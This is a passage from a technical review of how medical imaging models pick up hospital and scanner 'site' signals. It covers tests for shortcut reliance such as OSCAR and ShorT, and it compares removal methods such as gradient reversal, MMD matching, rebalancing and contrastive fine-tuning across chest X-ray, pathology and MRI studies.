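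The networks trained without a link still encoded the machine. Their representations depended more on the machine than on the disease in the early and middle layers, and more on the disease in the deeper layers. Bender and colleagues found no sign that the remaining machine information substantially affected the predictions, so this is a good example of harmless encoding.

The machine was perfectly identifiable, while the best disease AUC without a link between machine and disease was about 0.77, so weaker links might do less harm when the disease is easier to detect. Both machines were at one hospital and were different versions of the same model, so the study shows reliance on a machine but not how large the effect would be between hospitals.

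Retraining is a fair test only if nothing changes except the link between hospital and disease. If a developer balances hospitals by discarding images, the new model also has less data. In the two-hospital example, bringing A's disease rate down to 5% leaves only 82 diseased images out of 450. The comparison model should therefore be trained on the same number of diseased images and the same number of healthy images as the balanced model, but with the original link intact.

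### Comparing where three models look

Achara and colleagues also use a balanced model as a reference, but they compare heat maps instead of accuracy. Their method, OSCAR, needs three networks: the model under test, a disease model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected attribute. In their experiments the attribute was sex, but a developer could replace the sex model with a hospital classifier.

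For each test image, OSCAR makes a heat map for each network, divides it into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. It then takes the median rank of each square over all images. Finally, it computes the partial correlation between the tested model's ranking and the attribute model's, controlling for the balanced model's ranking. The correlation is high if the tested model differs from the balanced one in the same regions that help predict the attribute.

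On CheXpert, the tested model was trained on 10,000 images, only 50 of which conflicted with the link between sex and effusion. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for InceptionV3. As the researchers added conflicting images, it fell towards zero and worst-group accuracy rose.

Linear probes indicated bias much less consistently. For ResNet-50, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.924 in the biased model and 0.909 in the balanced one. For InceptionV3, the gap was larger (0.877 versus 0.758). A developer with only the ResNet-50 probe scores would have had little reason to suspect that one model was far more biased than the other.

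OSCAR assumes that a grid square covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient's image. It also depends on the quality of the heat maps, and two networks can use the same region for different reasons. When Achara and colleagues tried reducing the influence of the suspect regions in CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 but fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for InceptionV3. The maps were therefore more useful for detecting the shortcut than for fixing it, possibly because the signs of sex and effusion overlap across much of the chest.

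### Shortcut testing (ShorT)

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, proposed a way to vary encoding directly. ShorT trains many versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees, then checks whether the versions with stronger encoding also have larger performance gaps between groups. The researchers studied age and race. For a hospital version, a developer would follow these steps:

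1. Add a second output to the disease network that predicts the hospital from the same final representation.
2. Multiply the training signal from this output by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of the hospital, a negative one weakens it, and zero gives ordinary training.
3. Train models over a wide range of factors, with several random seeds for each. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five seeds, or 125 models.
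4. Freeze each model and measure the encoding with a new site probe.
5. Measure how much sensitivity and the false-positive rate differ between hospitals.
6. Discard models with unacceptable disease performance, then calculate the rank correlation between encoding and the performance gap.

Because age is continuous, Brown and colleagues measured the gap by fitting one logistic curve for how sensitivity changed with age and another for the false-positive rate, then averaging the sizes of the two slopes. They call this measure separation. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a change in performance of about 10.5% per decade of age.

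They first trained models to detect pleural effusion on NIH chest X-rays. They also made a biased dataset with a stronger link between age and disease, and a balanced one with almost none. The table includes two further tests, on race and enlarged hearts in CheXpert and on age and acne in skin photographs. A positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding tended to have larger performance gaps.

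| Task | Average age difference, patients with and without the condition | Correlation between encoding and gap | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, by race | – | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

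The effusion models are strong evidence that encoding alone is a poor warning sign. Brown and colleagues selected models that encoded age about equally well, meaning that a probe predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% per decade in those trained on biased data.

The acne model encoded age strongly and was less sensitive for older patients, but the researchers found no systematic link between the age encoding and the lower sensitivity. They suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels. The result is not clear-cut, because the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and the acne test may have narrowly missed statistical significance.

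ShorT tests a training setup rather than a single finished model, and it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It also assumes that the added output changes little except the encoding. This is doubtful with strong negative factors, which can also remove disease information. On the original effusion data, models with weaker age encoding were slightly fairer but worse at detecting the disease.

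A developer can't replace the 125 models with successive checkpoints from one run. The model's encoding of the hospital and its performance gaps may both grow as training continues, and would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

### When the patients really differ

Hospitals often treat different kinds of patients, and a good model should give different scores to people with different illnesses. If hospital A is a referral centre whose patients have larger effusions, a site probe could use effusion size to predict the hospital, and average disease scores would differ even if the hospitals used identical scanners.

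Changing an image's look helps here because it keeps the patient the same. If hospital A's patients still have higher scores after their images take on hospital B's look, the remaining difference probably comes from anatomy, provided the edit removed the site signal. Comparing patients of similar age and disease severity is another check, though it misses unrecorded differences.

The distinction is harder to draw when how an image was acquired is related to the patient's condition. At Mount Sinai, for example, signs that an X-ray came from a portable machine also indicated severe illness. A model that used these signs would fail the image-editing test but might still do well at another hospital that chose machines in the same way. It would become less reliable if a hospital started using portable machines for healthier patients.

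Even at the training hospitals, a model that relies on a hospital's disease rate becomes less reliable if that rate changes.

### Reading the measurements together

Image editing and direction removal are fast enough to run throughout training. Testing two versions of each of 200 images at 20 checkpoints means processing 8,000 images, which takes 80 seconds at 100 images a second. Retraining and ShorT are better kept for cases where these faster tests suggest a problem.

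The table below combines these tests with the earlier measurements. The second-to-last column assumes that the edit hides the original hospital without changing the anatomy. No study has validated these combinations as a diagnostic rule, and one model can fit several rows. As explained earlier, a good within-hospital AUC doesn't rule out a shortcut.

| Site-probe trend, balanced images | Within-hospital AUC | Held-out-hospital AUC | Disease score when only the acquisition look changes | Likely reading |
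| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low or falling | Rises | Rises | Barely changes | Useful generalisation |
| High or rising | Rises | Rises | Barely changes | Harmless encoding |
| Usually high or rising, but low if the cue is rare | Flat, or rises less than pooled AUC | Flat or falls | Moves towards the disease rate of the imitated hospital | Site reliance |
| No typical pattern | Peaks, then falls while training AUC keeps rising | Peaks, then falls | Barely changes | Memorisation of individual images |
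| High or rising, but lower among patients of similar severity | Rises | Rises if the disease looks similar there | Barely changes, though average scores differ between hospitals | Real differences in patients |
| High or rising | Rises | Rises where staff choose machines in the same way | Changes | Acquisition cue that reflects how ill patients are |
| No typical pattern | Rises | Low | Barely changes between training hospitals | Unfamiliar scanner or patients at the new hospital |

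## Does removing site signal improve performance at new hospitals?

Removing site signal can improve performance at new hospitals, but the direct evidence shows gains of only about two percentage points, and site-probe accuracy can fall sharply without any gain. Comparing finished models can't settle whether lowering a model's site-probe accuracy makes it generalise better. Grisi and colleagues found that CRoMa, their neighbourhood measure, closely tracked shortcut learning across pathology models, but those models also differed in size and training data. Training the same model with and without a removal step is more informative.

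### Three removal methods

Gradient reversal trains a network against a hospital classifier. The network has a disease output and a hospital output, both reading the same representation. Each training step does three things:

1. It adjusts the hospital output's own weights to predict the hospital better.
2. It adjusts the disease output and the shared layers to predict disease better.
3. It works out how the shared layers should change to help the hospital output, then applies the opposite change, multiplied by λ.

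The shared layers therefore minimise:

disease cross-entropy − λ × hospital cross-entropy

Feature disentanglement keeps the site information but moves it elsewhere. It splits the representation into one part for disease, z₁, and one for the hospital, z₂. Each part has its own linear output, and the loss includes a penalty D for statistical dependence between them:

average of the disease and hospital cross-entropies + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

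One choice for D is distance correlation, which is high when images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Another is an estimate of mutual information. The disease prediction uses only z₁.

Distribution matching compares the representations from two hospitals directly, usually with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It first measures the similarity of two representations as k = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²), which is 1 for identical representations and near 0 for distant ones. Then:

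MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each hospital and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.4. It falls to zero when the two hospitals' representations have the same distribution. The training loss is the disease cross-entropy plus λ × MMD².

### Gradient reversal on chest X-rays

In April 2026, Bouaziz and Chebouba tested whether gradient reversal improves transfer between chest X-ray collections. They further trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on X-rays from the NIH and CheXpert collections, without using diagnoses. The network learned to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations. A second version added gradient reversal.

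They then froze each network and trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH labels. Their main test set came from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which they treated as an unseen hospital. They also trained a new site probe on each frozen network, using equal numbers of NIH and CheXpert images. The table gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Network | Site-probe accuracy (chance 0.50) | AUC, RSNA | AUC, CheXpert |
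| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet weights only | nearly perfect | 0.674 ± 0.015 | – |
| Pretrained on both sites | 0.989 ± 0.002 | 0.780 ± 0.020 | 0.731 ± 0.055 |
| Same, with gradient reversal | 0.850 ± 0.005 | 0.724 ± 0.096 | 0.800 ± 0.040 |

Pretraining produced the largest gain on RSNA and left the site almost perfectly decodable. Gradient reversal removed some site information, but the average RSNA score fell by 0.056, and scores varied almost five times as much between seeds. With three seeds, that fall is about as large as its standard error, so it doesn't establish that gradient reversal hurt performance. The CheXpert score rose, but that test set had only eight pneumonia cases, and an AUC from so few has a standard error of about 0.1.

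A more serious problem with the test is that the "unseen hospital" had also supplied the labelled training images. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, built the RSNA collection by relabelling 30,000 X-rays from the NIH's public dataset, and RSNA also names the NIH as the source. Some X-rays may therefore have been in both sets. The RSNA result shows that a model can lose site information without a reliable gain in AUC, but it isn't a test at a new hospital.

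The benefit of pretraining on several sites is also uncertain. Bouaziz and Chebouba compared it with ImageNet weights, not with pretraining on one hospital's X-rays, so the gain may have come from pretraining on X-rays rather than from using several sites.

### Why removal can hurt

Removing site signal is risky when hospitals have different disease rates. In the earlier two-hospital example, 40% of A's patients and 5% of B's have the disease. If gradient reversal works perfectly, the representations from A and B have the same distribution, so any disease classifier built on them must flag the same share of patients at both hospitals.

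If the classifier flags 40% of patients at each hospital, it can be right about everyone at A but must wrongly flag at least 35% of patients at B. If it flags 5%, it must miss the disease in at least 35% of patients at A. At any share in between, it makes errors at both hospitals, and the two error rates add up to at least 35 percentage points. Since the hospitals are the same size, at least 17.5% of all patients are misclassified, even if the disease is obvious on the image.

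In the earlier example, a site probe scores 67.5% from perfect disease information alone, so lowering its score to 50% means removing some of that information.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on the combined error at two sites whose label rates differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that aligning the sites more closely raises this bound. The bound applies to any algorithm that aligns the sites' full distributions, including gradient reversal and ordinary MMD.

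Removing site signal isn't necessarily safe when disease rates are equal, either. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which ordinary training outperforms alignment, and points out that alignment can discard information needed to predict the label. A developer can't measure that loss at a new hospital without labels from that hospital. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that the size of the loss in practice is unclear.

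### Matching patients with the same diagnosis

One way to avoid the disease-rate problem is to match sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy. The loss then penalises only differences between patients with the same diagnosis, so the hospitals can have different disease rates.

Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, tested whether removing site signal helps models classify two types of lung cancer at new hospitals. They fine-tuned two pathology foundation models, UNI and CONCH-v1.5, on patches from four hospitals and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all 15 combinations. Each hospital supplied 300 patches, split equally between the two cancer types. Removing site signal raised average balanced accuracy at the unseen hospitals from 81.6% to 83.8% for UNI and from 80.5% to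 82.5% for CONCH-v1.5. Two standard methods for evening out stain colours lowered it.

The gains were larger when the researchers had unlabelled images from the target hospital. With one source hospital, accuracy rose by 6.0 points for UNI and 8.1 for CONCH-v1.5. Because the target images have no labels, matching by class depends on the classifier's predictions for them. When 70% of the target images were of one cancer type, the gains shrank to 1.7 and 2.5 points.

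The improvement was fairly consistent in these tests at other hospitals. But the baseline was a linear classifier on the original frozen model, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning itself. Repeating the fine-tuning with λ set to zero would separate its effect from that of removing site signal.

### An institution classifier at 50%

In *Improving Generalization of Deep Learning for Brain Metastases Segmentation Across Institutions*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used MMD to reduce differences between MRI scans from four hospital datasets. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs a scan, and used MMD to align the compressed versions from different hospitals. They then trained a segmentation network, which outlines each tumour, on the reconstructed scans.

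Before alignment, a linear classifier identified the institution from the compressed scans with 91.0% accuracy. After alignment, its accuracy fell to 50.0%, mostly from predicting "UCSF" (the University of California, San Francisco). Always predicting "UCSF" would be right 43.6% of the time, because UCSF supplied 323 of the 740 patients. The paper instead compares the 50.0% with 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four equally large groups.

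The 50% accuracy therefore comes mostly from guessing the largest group. A classifier falls back on that guess when it finds little site information, so the alignment probably removed much of what a linear classifier could use. The result doesn't show that the alignment removed all site signal, because what remains could be faint or detectable only with a more powerful probe. Balanced accuracy would have been clearer, since always answering "UCSF" scores 25% on that measure.

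The classifier also tested only part of what the segmentation network receives. The autoencoder's skip connections carry details from the original scan into the reconstruction, bypassing the compressed version. The reconstructions closely resembled the originals, so they may still have contained a lot of site signal.

Segmentation improved at all four institutions. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of tumours found with the share of detections that were tumours.

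| Institution | Patients | F1, original scans | F1, reconstructed scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford | 105 | 0.563 | 0.618 |
| UCSF | 323 | 0.702 | 0.792 |
| UCLM (Spain) | 209 | 0.805 | 0.874 |
| PKG (lung-cancer patients) | 103 | 0.728 | 0.827 |

Average F1 rose from 0.700 to 0.778, and a measure of error in the tumour outlines fell from 11.3 to 3.9 mm. But all four institutions had supplied training data, so this was internal validation. The study also didn't separate the effect of alignment from that of reconstructing the scans.

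Results were mixed with fewer institutions. When Yang and colleagues used only Stanford and UCSF, removing site signal raised F1 from 0.536 to 0.638 at Stanford but lowered it from 0.819 to 0.772 at UCSF. The UCSF score of 0.819, obtained without removing site signal, was also higher than both UCSF scores with four institutions.

### Rebalancing compared with removal

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared removal methods with rebalancing the training data. One task was to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans where a filter imitated acquisition noise. In both tasks, 95% of training images followed the link between shortcut and disease.

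Rebalancing meant training the network on the rare combinations more often. The table gives AUC on test images with the link reversed, and how accurately a nearest-neighbour vote could identify the shortcut from the part of the representation used for disease (chance is 50%).

| Method | AUC, effusion | Sex identified | AUC, drusen | Filter identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
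| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| MMD | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone almost matched the best methods. Sex was about as easy to identify after rebalancing as after gradient reversal, but AUC was 0.20 higher with rebalancing. Combining MMD with rebalancing made the filter easier to identify than ordinary training did, but raised AUC from 0.74 to 0.93. A site probe would therefore have been a poor way to rank these models by AUC.

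Removing site signal did help on the eye scans, where combining distance correlation with rebalancing raised AUC from 0.90 to 0.98. On the X-rays, this combination took three minutes to train, compared with two for rebalancing alone and 52 for mutual information.

MMD's poor results may reflect how the benchmark used it. Müller and Berens applied it between z₁ and z₂, and suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. Another possible reason is that matching the distributions of z₁ and z₂ doesn't make the two independent. If they were exact copies, their distributions would match perfectly.

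The benefits depended on how strong the link was. For the eye scans, gains were clear only when about 90% or more of the training images followed the link, while some methods helped on the X-rays at 70–85%. Neither shortcut was the hospital an image came from, and the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The benchmark therefore shows how to reduce reliance on a known shortcut, but it doesn't measure how well a model will do at a new hospital.

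### Fine-tuning on the same tissue

Pathology laboratories can scan one piece of tissue on several machines, which allows a safer kind of removal. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) describes the steps:

1. Take 900 small areas of tissue, each imaged under the same two combinations of scanner and stain.
2. For an area in the first set, compare its representation with all 900 in the second set.
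3. Adjust the network to make the matching area more similar and the other 899 less similar.

With s for similarity and τ for a fixed scaling constant, the basic loss is:

−ln[exp(s with the match ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all 900 candidates of exp(s ÷ τ)]

All the candidates share one scanner and stain, so recognising those can't help the network find the match. Every tissue type also appears with every combination of scanner and stain, so tissue type is unrelated to either in the fine-tuning data. This avoids the problem of disease rates differing between hospitals.

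In July 2026, the preprint *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reported gains in robustness and task performance across ten models. On average, the Robustness Index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The preprint's headline 43% gain in performance refers to a score based on model rankings, not accuracy. According to the November paper, the preprint does not specify its training method.

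For one model, Phikon-v2, clusters of lymph-node patches corresponded to medical centres before fine-tuning and to tumour status afterwards. The fine-tuning data included none of those five centres, so this is good evidence that the change in representation carries over to new hospitals. However, the paper acknowledges that the index doesn't directly measure performance on specific diagnostic tasks there.

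The November paper found similar average gains in seven models, along with some losses. On one set of tissue-classification tasks from The Cancer Genome Atlas, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the average drop in those 20 was 5.0 points. In that archive, each site code belongs to one combination of institution and cancer type, so a model can use the site to identify the cancer. The lower scores could mean that the models relied less on this shortcut or that they lost useful biological information, and the experiments can't distinguish the two. Predicted probabilities also became less reliable in four of the seven models.

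### A probe used in training is no longer a check

Gradient reversal trains the network to produce features that one hospital classifier can't use to identify the site. Low accuracy from that classifier may mean that the site information is gone, or only that it is now in a form the classifier can't use. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports lower hospital-classification accuracy after gradient reversal. This confirms that the method had its intended effect on the classifier, but separate evidence is needed to show that the model performs better at new hospitals.

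The same problem arises if a developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest site-probe score. In the November pathology study, the researchers chose checkpoints by Robustness Index, and they say the improvement in the index is therefore not an independent finding. Their results on other tasks are better evidence.

After removing site signal, a developer should train new probes, including a nonlinear one, on patients not used to train the model or select checkpoints. Even then, a low probe score is evidence only about the site labels the probe was trained to predict. Müller and Berens, citing DeGrave and colleagues, warn that a model may switch to another shortcut when it loses the first. The developer should therefore judge the removal by how well the model predicts disease at a hospital not used for training or for choosing the method.

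### What to do after a warning

A high site-probe score is not a reason to remove site signal if image editing and held-out-hospital tests show no sign that the model relies on it. If they do show signs of reliance, the evidence favours trying the easier and safer responses first. No study has tested this whole sequence.

1. **Check the data.** Compare disease rates and labelling rules across hospitals, look through the images for markers and reversed brightness, and trace every dataset to its original source. The overlap between RSNA and the NIH shows why the last check matters.

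2. **Rebalance.** Give every hospital the same disease rate in training, by resampling or by weighting the loss. In the two-hospital example, raising B's rate to 40% means showing each of its 50 diseased images about 13 times per epoch, so the network may memorise them. Collecting more diseased cases from B would be better. The model will also overestimate risk at B unless the developer corrects its probabilities for the true rate of 5%. If all the diseased images come from one hospital, resampling can't help, and new data is the only option.

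3. **Add sites.** Zech and colleagues' pooled model scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital model, although that test had few pneumonia cases. Each new site should supply both sick and healthy patients. In the mammography study described earlier, adding only abnormal cases from outside lowered AUC at the original site.

4. **Try removal.** Start with balanced data and match patients within each diagnosis, or use images of the same tissue from several scanners. Run several seeds with and without the removal term, keeping everything else the same. Keep the term only if disease performance improves at a held-out hospital without becoming much less stable between seeds. If a small set of images without the shortcut is available, distillation from a specialist teacher is an alternative.
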